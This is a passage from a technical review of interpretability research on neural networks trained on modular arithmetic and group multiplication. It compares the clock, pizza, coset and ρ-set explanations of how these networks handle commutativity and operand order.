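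They trained 20 networks on each task and plotted the violation at various epochs against whether the network had reached perfect test accuracy. Networks had generalized below a soft threshold of violation, but not above it.

Perfect accuracy would produce this threshold even if symmetry played no causal role. A network that gives the right answer with near certainty gives almost the same distribution for a + b and b + a, so its symmetry violation must be small. The threshold would be more informative if a low violation at one epoch predicted generalization at a later epoch. Hwang and Park mainly report that low violation and generalization coincide. Tan and Huang observed roughly the same timing but interpret it differently.

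Subtraction brings out the problem. It is the only non-commutative operation among the six that Hwang and Park use in modular arithmetic, so they need a stand-in for commutativity. They use the identity

x − (−y) = y − (−x)

Both sides equal x + y. In the equations the network receives, this pairs a − b with (−b) − (−a). For example, mod 5, −3 is 2 and −1 is 4, so the stand-in compares 1 − 3 with 2 − 4, which both equal 3.

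This avoids one confound, because an order-blind network has to give 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 the same answer but need not do so for 1 − 3 and 2 − 4. But an accurate network still passes automatically. The two equations usually share no operand, only a result, so the stand-in is a form of equal-value consistency, which Kvinge and colleagues use as a control. If violations of it fall with generalization, as violations of commutativity do for addition, the simplest explanation is that both fall because accuracy rises.

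Hwang and Park also add the violations to the training loss as a symmetry penalty. Networks then generalized sooner across their tasks, and the penalty helped more than ones that only encouraged low-dimensional embeddings. In a two-layer perceptron trained on 80% of the addition table without weight decay, the symmetry penalty made generalization up to 100 times faster. The perceptron also reached perfect test accuracy with neither the penalty nor weight decay.

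These penalties reveal answers in the same way as Tan and Huang's. An associativity penalty can reveal even more, because it links the answers to several equations at once. A useful control would link the same number of equations whose results are equal but that no named law relates. For addition, it could pair a + b with (a − 10) + (b + 10). If this penalty worked just as well, commutativity and associativity would have no special role in the speed-up.

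Their explanation of the circle also has a gap. They prove that a one-dimensional compact abelian group must be a circle, but their argument first places the numbers on an interval with its ends joined, which is already a circle. The argument makes the final geometry plausible but doesn't derive it from the two laws.

### Ruling out accuracy and order-blindness

On a commutative task, accurate networks and order-blind networks both pass every output test of symmetry. But the timing results rule out order-blindness early in training. An order-blind network would score 100% on the abelian test and show zero violation of commutativity from the first step. The networks in both studies failed these tests at first, so they were using order while they memorized.

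They may have stopped using it later. Tan and Huang also measured the distance between the logits for a + b and b + a. In ordinary training, it fell to about zero and stayed there. In training with noise, it fluctuated even after test accuracy reached 100%, so 100% accuracy does not require the logits to match. The logits would also match if they depended only on the sum, but then 10 + 30 and 15 + 25 would get the same logits too. Measuring the distance between the logits for such pairs would distinguish a network that only ignores order from one whose logits depend only on the sum.

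Replacing the position embeddings of both operands, p₁ and p₂, with their average, (p₁ + p₂)/2, could test whether a trained one-layer transformer still uses position. Without normalization layers, the network then has no information about operand order. If its logits for addition do not change, it was not using order. If its accuracy falls sharply, it was using position to read the operands, and its matching answers for (a, b) and (b, a) must come from how it learned to process them. The same replacement should reduce the accuracy of a network trained on subtraction mod 113 to at most 50.4%.

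Yildirim's experiment shows why non-commutative controls matter. He forced a one-layer transformer to attend equally to both operands and the equals sign, reasoning that this would make its output independent of order and so suit it to a commutative task. On addition mod 113, all ten networks with standard normalization reached 100% test accuracy without the usual grokking delay. These results alone don't show that building in commutativity removed the delay.

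But networks with the same uniform attention reached about 99% accuracy on S5, where an order-blind network can get at most 52.9%, so they must have been using order. Normalization probably made this possible. It rescales each operand's vector after the position embedding is added, and the scaling factor depends on the combination of operand and position. The same operand can therefore count for more in first place than in second, even with equal attention weights. Uniform attention removed the delay on addition without making the network order-blind, which accuracy on addition alone could not have shown.

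Chang and colleagues' five-operator experiment avoids both confounds, but unlike Kvinge and colleagues, they did not track whether the network followed the laws as it trained. Measuring symmetric consistency for each operator throughout training would show whether the network first treats all operators alike and then separates them, or learns to ignore order only for + and ⊕.

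## Algorithms recovered from networks trained on commutative operations

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113 to work out how it calculates its answers. The network represents numbers as angles, and it gives the same answer for either order of the operands without a separate rule for swapping them.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the same point, just as adding p gives the same number modulo p. The network can also place consecutive numbers k places apart on the circle. The number a then has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and k is called the frequency.

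For each frequency, the network works with coordinates on the circle:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), so it is a weighted sum of the two coordinates from step 2.

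The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Take 2 + 4 mod 5 with k = 1, so that each step is 72°. The number 2 is at 144°, with coordinates (−0.81, 0.59), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The formulas in step 2 give (0.31, 0.95), which is the point at 72°, where the number 1 sits. These are the scores for each answer, along with those for k = 2:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
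|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but a second widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Extra frequencies matter much more for larger moduli. With modulus 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network of Nanda and colleagues adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

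The evidence for this algorithm is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Other kinds of networks also concentrate on a few frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the top five frequencies account for 98.5% of the Fourier energy in a transformer's embeddings for addition mod 97, and for about 75% in two perceptrons.

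### Where commutativity appears

Swapping a and b does not change the cosine formula in step 2, because cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) are each the same in either order. In the sine formula, the swap exchanges the two products, sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb), so their sum stays the same only if the network weights them equally.

Nanda and colleagues found that, at all five frequencies, the two products in the sine formula have the same weight to three significant figures (both are 44.1 at frequency 14, for example). In the cosine formula, where commutativity doesn't require equal weights, the weights differ by up to 8%. The main terms of the network's calculation are therefore closer to being exactly commutative than to being exact addition. A network that couldn't distinguish the order of its operands would also give the two sine products equal weight, so these measurements don't show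 whether this network can distinguish it.

The identity law follows from the same formulas. Zero is at angle 0, with coordinates (1, 0), and putting these into step 2 returns the other operand's coordinates. This may be why Kvinge and colleagues found no early jump in accuracy on equations with the identity.

Subtraction needs only two sign changes. The sine formula becomes sin(wa)cos(wb) − cos(wa)sin(wb), so swapping the operands now reverses its sign and negates the answer.

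### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock and describe another, the pizza. They trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 equations for addition mod 59. The input was the two operands, a and b, and the network gave its answer at the position of b. The clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input. They therefore also trained a network with constant attention weights to see what it would do instead.

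That network starts by averaging the two embeddings, much as the toy model of Liu and colleagues adds them:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The result is a point inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. The first factor can be negative, which moves the point to the opposite side of the centre. But doubling the angle gives the right sum either way, because the 180° difference becomes a full turn.

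The feed-forward layer can do this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a more general explanation. Each neuron measures the averaged point along its own direction, given by a phase φ, and sets negative values to zero. It then contributes to the score of answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). If many neurons have phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral over φ. Up to a constant, the integral is the pizza's score:

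|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the operands are. For addition mod 5 with k = 1, the first factor is 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.31 for 2 + 4, so the network's output is much less confident for 2 + 4, even though both sums equal 1.

Operands on opposite sides of the circle are the hardest to add. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two operands are exactly opposite, but some are close. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles and 100% for six.

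Neurons can also compensate through their second-strongest frequency. *Modular addition without black-boxes* finds that this frequency is almost always twice the main one, with a phase of about 2φ + π. The same kind of integral for this component gives a score proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). This score supports the right answer when the operands are nearly opposite, which is where the main component is weakest. A network that averages its embeddings can therefore produce scores much like those of the clock algorithm.

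### Which algorithm ignores order

The pizza algorithm depends on averaging the embeddings of the two inputs, after which later layers cannot determine whether, for example, 2 or 4 came first. The clock algorithm has no step that discards order. It can weight sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) separately, so it is commutative only because training makes those weights equal.

Constant attention did not force Zhong and colleagues' network to use the pizza's order-blind average. The network gives its answer at the second operand, and the residual connection adds that operand's vector once more. If M stands for the combined effect of the attention heads, the vector that reaches the feed-forward layer is

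x₂ + M(x₁ + x₂)

The network learned to treat the operands almost identically, even though it could have used the extra x₂ to tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues also found the Pizza algorithm in a much wider network with ordinary attention, after several tries. So a transformer that can use operand order sometimes learns to ignore it, at least when the task never depends on it.

### What gradient symmetricity detects

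Zhong and colleagues use a measure called gradient symmetricity to tell the two algorithms apart. They compute the gradients of an answer c's score Q with respect to each operand's embedding, ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity of these two gradients, averaged over a sample of operands and answers. It was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for one with ordinary attention.

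If Q depends only on E_a + E_b, the two gradients are equal and the measure is 100%. For a clock with a single frequency, the formulas above give a first gradient at the angle w(c − b) and a second at w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)). This averages to zero over all pairs of operands.

The name "gradient symmetricity" is misleading here, because the metric compares the two operands' gradients within a + b, whereas commutativity relates the first operand's gradient in a + b to the second operand's gradient in b + a. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the network treats a + b and b + a differently. For example, the clock algorithm is perfectly commutative and has a gradient symmetricity of zero.

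A high value doesn't prove that a network ignores operand order either. Suppose a network computes some function of E_a + 2E_b. Its two gradients always point in the same direction, so gradient symmetricity is 100%, but swapping the operands changes the input to that function. A high value is good evidence that the network combines its embeddings linearly before doing anything else. Swapping the operands and comparing all the logits is a better test of whether it ignores order.

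### Adapting the pizza to subtraction

The pizza can subtract if the second operand has a different embedding. The network needs to place b at the angle −wb, which is its mirror image across the horizontal axis. Averaging then gives a point at half the angle of a − b, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a + b)/2)| · cos(w(a − b − c))

For 1 − 3 mod 5, the network places 1 at 72° and the reflected 3 at 144°. Their average is 108°, which doubles to 216°, the angle of the correct answer, 3. For 3 − 1, the angles are 216° and 288°. Their average is 252°, which doubles to 504°, equivalent to 144°, the angle of the correct answer, 2. The addition still ignores order, but the vectors now depend on which operand comes first.

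Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition, but not subtraction, with separate embeddings for the two operands. Both the pizza and clock algorithms still appeared, and the two sets of embeddings often lined up, though not always exactly. In one pizza network, a circle for the second operand was rotated so that its 3 fell almost on top of the first operand's 6. The score from that circle is near its maximum for 6 + 3 but lower for 3 + 6, so the network's logits differ between the two orders even though its answer is the same.

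These results should also hold for subtraction, because the relabelling that makes subtraction as easy as addition for a perceptron with separate inputs also works for separate embeddings. The network should therefore learn the pizza algorithm as often on subtraction as on addition.

With shared embeddings, the network itself has to distinguish the first operand from the second. In the constant-attention network, only the extra x₂ from the residual connection does this. If the network instead gave its answer at an equals sign, the residual connection would add the equals sign's vector, and the output would not depend on the order of the operands. The network could then get at most 50.8% of subtraction mod 59 right.

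### A common description of both algorithms

Later work suggests that the clock and the pizza are less distinct than their names imply. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined the input to each neuron in the first feed-forward layer, before the neuron sets negative values to zero. In perceptrons and in transformers with either kind of attention, most of these inputs closely fit a simple formula:

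cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R are fixed for each neuron, so the formula is a function of a plus a function of b, with no product of the two. Nanda and colleagues had found products of sines and cosines, but they measured neurons after the non-linear step, which can create such products from a sum.

If a neuron's two phases are equal, it responds identically to (a, b) and (b, a). If this holds for every neuron at a frequency, the layer's inputs depend only on the sum of the embeddings, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are unrelated, the layer keeps separate coordinates for a and b, and commutativity has to come from combining many neurons, as in the network of He and colleagues. The formula also covers subtraction, for which the pizza algorithm needs opposite phases, φ_R = −φ_L.

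Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, measured these phases in hundreds of networks trained on addition mod 59. The phases match in perceptrons that add the two embeddings, usually nearly match in both kinds of transformer, and vary widely in perceptrons that concatenate the embeddings. Even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation among neurons of one frequency, and the points formed a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure clock does not arise naturally in practice.

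They support this with a theorem, but it applies only to neurons that fit the formula above, so its assumptions already exclude the clock. Their case therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the formula. Most do, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also find neurons in ordinary-attention transformers that respond partly to a + b directly. Gradient symmetricity also differs considerably between the two kinds of transformer, though the values overlap. The researchers argue that this measure mainly detects whether φ_L and φ_R are equal. Transformers trained on addition seem to mostly use the pizza's first step, with ordinary attention letting them depart from it somewhat.

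A transformer and a concatenating perceptron can both reach 100% accuracy on a commutative operation, but the transformer discards most information about operand order in its first layer, while the perceptron keeps it and still gives symmetric answers. The transformer's architecture doesn't require it to discard this information.

McCracken and colleagues also explain how a few frequencies are enough to identify the right answer. In addition mod 66, a neuron with frequency 11 depends only on each operand's remainder on division by 6, because 11/66 = 1/6. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders for divisors with no common factor determine any number smaller than their product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13.

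A prime modulus has no divisors other than 1 and itself, but a neuron still responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets and argue that networks find the answer by intersecting them. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For addition mod 113, their bound implies that with four random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of outscoring every wrong answer by more than 10% of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies. Trained networks followed the logarithmic pattern for both prime and composite moduli, and those trained mod 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

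### Multiplication and the zero shortcut

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication mod a prime used all frequencies about equally, which suggested that multiplication needed a different algorithm from addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that this result came from listing the numbers in numerical order instead of by exponent. Every non-zero number mod 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the embedding has just four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 of the 512 neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency each, compared with none in numerical order.

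The order in which the numbers are listed can greatly change the results of a spectral analysis. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) built two artificial multiplication networks that used different frequencies. Their spectra had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 when the numbers were in ordinary order and zero when they were listed by exponent.

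The exponents may also explain a puzzle in the 2024 results. Reusing a transformer that had learned addition helped with learning multiplication, and vice versa, but embeddings from one task did not work for the other. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* suggests that the two operations share a symmetry that subtraction lacks. A more specific explanation is that both tasks add angles but arrange the numbers around the circle in different orders. Multiplication would then be commutative because adding exponents is commutative.

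Zero doesn't fit this scheme because it is not a power of 3 or of any other non-zero number. It also breaks cancellation, since 0 × 2 = 0 × 3. The multiplication table mod 59 has 3,481 equations. Of these, 117 contain a zero (59 with zero first and 59 with zero second, less one because 0 × 0 is counted twice), and all have the answer 0. Truong excluded them as a "degenerate shortcut" that inflates accuracy and distorts the frequency analysis.

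A network can multiply by zero correctly by always outputting zero, without using the other operand or its position. The same answer to 0 × 4 and 4 × 0 is therefore not evidence that the network treats 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 alike.

Zero's effect on accuracy depends on the size of the table. A network that knows the rule for zero and otherwise guesses among the non-zero answers would score about 5% mod 59, compared with 1.7% for pure guessing, but 52% mod 5. For the larger tables used in most experiments, the distortion of the frequency analysis is therefore the better reason to leave zero out. Yildirim kept it in the table mod 113, where only 225 of the 12,769 equations contain a zero. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives explicit weights for multiplication and handles zero as a separate case.

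### Composite moduli

When the modulus is not prime, some nonzero numbers also lack a multiplicative inverse. For example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both equal 2 mod 6, so 2 cannot be cancelled and has no inverse. Multiplication is still commutative and associative, and 1 is still the identity, but the nonzero numbers do not form a group.

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied how a one-layer transformer learns the whole multiplication table mod 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sort the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Mod 6, for example, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. When no prime divides the modulus more than once, each class is a group under multiplication with its own identity. In {2, 4} the identity is 4, because 4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4 mod 6. Mod 165 there are eight classes, the largest with 80 numbers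 and the smallest containing only zero.

Chen and colleagues propose that the network first determines the class of the product and then finds the answer within it. In a group, a network can score an answer c by testing whether a × b × c⁻¹ is the identity, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. When some elements have no inverse, they suggest that the network uses the inverse of c within its class. For example, 4 × 3 = 12 mod 15, and 12 belongs to the class {3, 6, 9, 12}, whose identity is 6. The inverse of 12 within that class is 3, so the correct answer, 12, passes the test because 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ≡ 6 (mod 15).

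The network's embeddings support part of this account. When Chen and colleagues arranged the numbers by class and then by their position in the class's group, a few frequencies explained over 94% of the variation in each of the five largest classes. The embeddings of numbers in a class also occupied fewer dimensions than those of random sets of the same size. The weights of one attention head changed in blocks that matched the classes.

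The evidence for the scoring step is weaker. The proposed scores explained 99.4% of the variance in the logits for the class {55, 110}, but that class has only two candidates, so there is little variance to explain. For the 80 numbers that have inverses, the scores explained 71.2%, well below the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reached for addition. The comparison also covers only candidates from the correct class, so it doesn't test whether the network finds that class first. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational and plan to test it with activation patching and by removing parts of the network.

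The classes also allow a broader version of the zero shortcut, because the operands' classes determine the product's class, whichever operand comes first. A network that learned only this rule and guessed within the product's class would get about 10.4% of the table mod 165 right, compared with 0.6% for guessing at random. Leaving out equations with a zero operand would not even remove all the products equal to zero. The table has 945 of these, such as 15 × 11, and only 329 have zero as an operand.

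## Algorithms recovered from networks trained on non-commutative groups

Adding angles cannot work for a non-commutative group. If a network gives each element an angle, and the angle of a∘b is always the sum of the angles of a and b, then a∘b and b∘a have the same angle, so the angle cannot distinguish them when they differ. Giving each element several angles doesn't help, because a∘b and b∘a still have the same value for each angle. Matrices avoid this problem because the product of two matrices can depend on their order.

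### Two symmetries of a triangle as matrices

An equilateral triangle has its centre at the origin and its corners at A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). R and S stand for the rotation and the reflection in the earlier triangle example. The right-hand matrix in a product acts first, so SR means rotating and then reflecting. Likewise, a∘b in this section means b first, then a.

| Symmetry | Top row | Bottom row | Effect |
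|---|---|---|---|
| R | −0.5, −0.87 | 0.87, −0.5 | A to B, B to C, C to A |
| S | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | Swaps B and C |
| SR | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.87, 0.5 | Swaps A and C |
| RS | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.5 | Swaps A and B |

These matrices belong to a representation of the group, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a∘b). This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. The triangle group has two other irreducible representations, and both use single numbers instead of matrices. One assigns 1 to every element, and the other, called the sign, assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. Single numbers commute, so each of these two representations assigns the same number to SR and RS.

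The network also has to turn the matrix of the product into an answer. It can score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a∘b)ρ(c⁻¹). If c is correct, this is the identity matrix, which has trace 2. For SR, the two wrong reflections score −1, and one of them is RS, the answer to the reversed problem. The three rotations, including the identity, score 0.

### Representation matrices in a trained network

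Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks follow this procedure for any finite group:

1. The embeddings turn the operands into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(a∘b).
3. The output layer gives each candidate c the score tr(ρ(a∘b)ρ(c⁻¹)).

For addition mod 113, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the procedure reduces to the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found.

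Their main example is a perceptron trained on the 120 permutations in S5. It has separate embeddings for the left and right operands and a hidden layer of 128 neurons. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices from 1 × 1 to 6 × 6, and the network relied on two of them. One is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The other is the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

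Several measurements support the account. The traces for these two representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with that approximation lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 respond to the standard representation, seven respond to the sign, and two never fire. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that encodes the standard matrix of a∘b, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that encode only a or only b did not change the loss.

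The same pattern appeared in perceptrons and transformers trained on seven groups, five of them non-abelian. But networks with different random initializations often used different representations, even for the same group.

The S5 network learned the sign by about epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. The sign of a∘b always equals the sign of b∘a, so the network learned a part of the answer that doesn't depend on order long before it learned the rest. The sign alone only narrows 120 candidates to 60. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) reports something similar in transformers trained on D16, the 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. When many neurons first favoured the same representation, order-free representations accounted for 49% of the structure in the layer examined, compared with 15% in untrained networks.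 In the transformers trained on S5, the share was only 10%, so the pattern is not general.

The multiplication step is the least certain. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then sets the sum to zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). This is not multiplication, and Chughtai and colleagues do not explain in detail how the neurons combine to multiply 4 × 4 matrices. The matrix of a∘b accounts for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons.

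### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded that the network works out which cosets contain the product, without ever multiplying matrices.

Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element, always on the same side, gives a coset. In the triangle group, the identity and S form a subgroup because they are the two symmetries that leave A in place. The two symmetries that send A to C (the swap of A and C, and the rotation opposite to R) form one of its cosets.

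A neuron can test whether a∘b is in this coset. Since b acts first, it sends A to some corner, and a must then send that corner to C. Give the corners A, B and C the values 0, 1 and −1. The neuron adds two numbers:

- from a, the value of the corner that a sends to C
- from b, minus the value of the corner to which b sends A

The sum is zero exactly when the two corners are the same, that is, when a∘b sends A to C. For SR, the right operand R sends A to B, and the left operand S sends B to C, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. For RS, S leaves A in place, but R sends B to C, so the sum is 1 − 0 = 1. The neuron distinguishes the two orders because it uses different information from each operand.

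ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a single neuron can miss a mismatch. A second neuron with all its signs reversed detects those cases. When either neuron fires, the output layer lowers the scores of the candidates that send A to C. Nine such tests, one for each starting corner and destination, are more than enough to identify the product, and for S5 there are 25 tests.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of 720 permutations of six objects. In the vast majority of hidden neurons, each operand's contribution was almost constant on each coset of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 98% or 99% in the other two.

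They also tested the account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one operand's contribution should stop the two numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0% when they did this. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make each neuron a cleaner test, and this change lowered the loss.

Swapping the left and right embeddings lowered accuracy to about 1%, which Stander and colleagues take as evidence that the two embeddings encode different kinds of cosets. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the swap could also lower accuracy in a network trained on addition, where left and right cosets are the same. If the swap had only reversed the operands, the network would have answered b∘a, which is correct for the 5.8% of pairs in S5 that commute. An accuracy of 1% is close to random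 guessing, so the swap must have broken the match between each embedding and the weights that process it.

### Why the evidence fits both accounts

Chughtai and colleagues had found that the logits follow the traces of representation matrices. Stander and colleagues point out that counting cosets produces the same pattern. The triangle shows why. Take the product SR, which swaps A and C, and count how many corners each candidate sends to the same place as SR does:

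| Candidate | Trace score | Corners sent to the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A and C (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| Swap A and B | −1 | 0 |
| Swap B and C | −1 | 0 |
| Identity | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| Rotation opposite to R | 0 | 1 |

The count is always the trace plus one. The same holds for the standard representation of S5 if we count objects instead of corners. Adding one to every score does not change the prediction, so we cannot tell from the logits whether a network multiplied matrices or counted shared cosets.

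Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, apart from multiplying the permutations' signs. They also note that S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so descriptions based on cosets and on representations cannot be equivalent in general. For example, networks using the cosets of one particular subgroup could have activations concentrated on one representation in some runs and on a different one in others.

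### Corners that the matrices permute

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure in these networks that explains both sets of observations. The structure is based on ρ-sets, their name for small sets of vectors that the representation matrices permute. For the triangle group, the three vectors from the triangle's center to its corners form a ρ-set, since every symmetry sends corners to corners. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions.

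Each neuron uses two vectors p and q from the ρ-set and a direction u that all the neurons in the circuit share. Up to scaling, it computes

ReLU(p·ρ(a)u − u·ρ(b)q)

and its weight on the candidate c is −p·ρ(c)q. To recover the coset neuron above, let q be corner A, p be corner C and u be the vertical direction. Then u·ρ(b)q is the height of the corner to which b sends A, and p·ρ(a)u is the height of the corner that a sends to C. The heights of A, B and C are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, which are the values 0, 1 and −1 on a different scale. The weight on c is −1 if c sends A to C and 0.5 if it does not, so the neuron votes against exactly the candidates that it should.

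A complete circuit has one neuron for each choice of p and q, or nine for the triangle. When u is vertical, the correct answer always scores 1.73 and no other candidate scores more than 0.43.

Each operand's contribution is a weighted sum of the entries of a representation matrix, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues found these matrices. It also explains the cosets, because u·ρ(b)q depends only on where b sends q. Wu and colleagues prove that any contribution with both properties must have this form. The ρ-sets mainly add a description of how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier account specified.

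They also explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. S5 has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard one much more often. Its smallest ρ-set has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors and needs 100.

### Accuracy bounds derived from an explanation

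Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of elements of S5 gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works, whereas a good explanation should allow a shorter proof.

They use the trained weights to build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculate the margin between the correct answer's score and every other score in this network, then calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

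For the ρ-set explanation, one input is enough to check the idealized network. Its score for a candidate c depends only on a⁻¹∘c∘b⁻¹, so every pair of operands (a, b) produces the same set of scores, assigned to different candidates. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on S5. For 45 of them, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, which rules out order-blindness, since an order-blind network can reach only 52.9%. The guarantee was 0% for about half the networks and averaged 50.4% across all 100, although their actual accuracy averaged 100%. In many of the failures, the weights visibly departed from the explanation, because either the direction u varied between neurons or the network lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Without these networks, the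 guarantee averaged 91.7%.

The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. This doesn't prove it wrong, because Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal account into a calculation, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But the successful bounds support an explanation much more strongly than the earlier interventions did, because when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results were qualitatively similar.

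### Reading a law off the weights

Both teams had access to every weight and could test every input, yet they disagreed about what the networks computed. Inferring an operator law from a network therefore requires caution. If the same measurements also fit a procedure that looks up cosets, finding the entries of representation matrices in the embeddings is not enough to show that the network has associativity built in. A network that multiplies those matrices would seem to have it built in, because matrix multiplication is associative.

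The ρ-set account gives a more precise answer. Write F(a, b) for the network's answer to a∘b. Because the idealized scores depend only on a⁻¹∘c∘b⁻¹, the answers satisfy

F(g∘a, b) = g∘F(a, b) and F(a, b∘h) = F(a, b)∘h

for all elements g and h. When the network is right, the first equation says that (g∘a)∘b = g∘(a∘b), which is associativity. The two equations also imply that F(a, b) = a∘F(e, e)∘b, where e is the identity element. If the idealized network answers e∘e with e, it must therefore get the whole table right, including every equation with the identity.

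Any network with perfect accuracy satisfies these equations, even without this mechanism. That includes the networks for which Wu and colleagues could prove nothing. Testing the answers shows whether a law holds, but only the recovered mechanism can show whether it holds because of how the network computes or just because each answer happens to be right.

None of these accounts includes a rule for swapping operands. The network calculates the product in each order, and in S5 the two answers match only for the 840 ordered pairs that commute.

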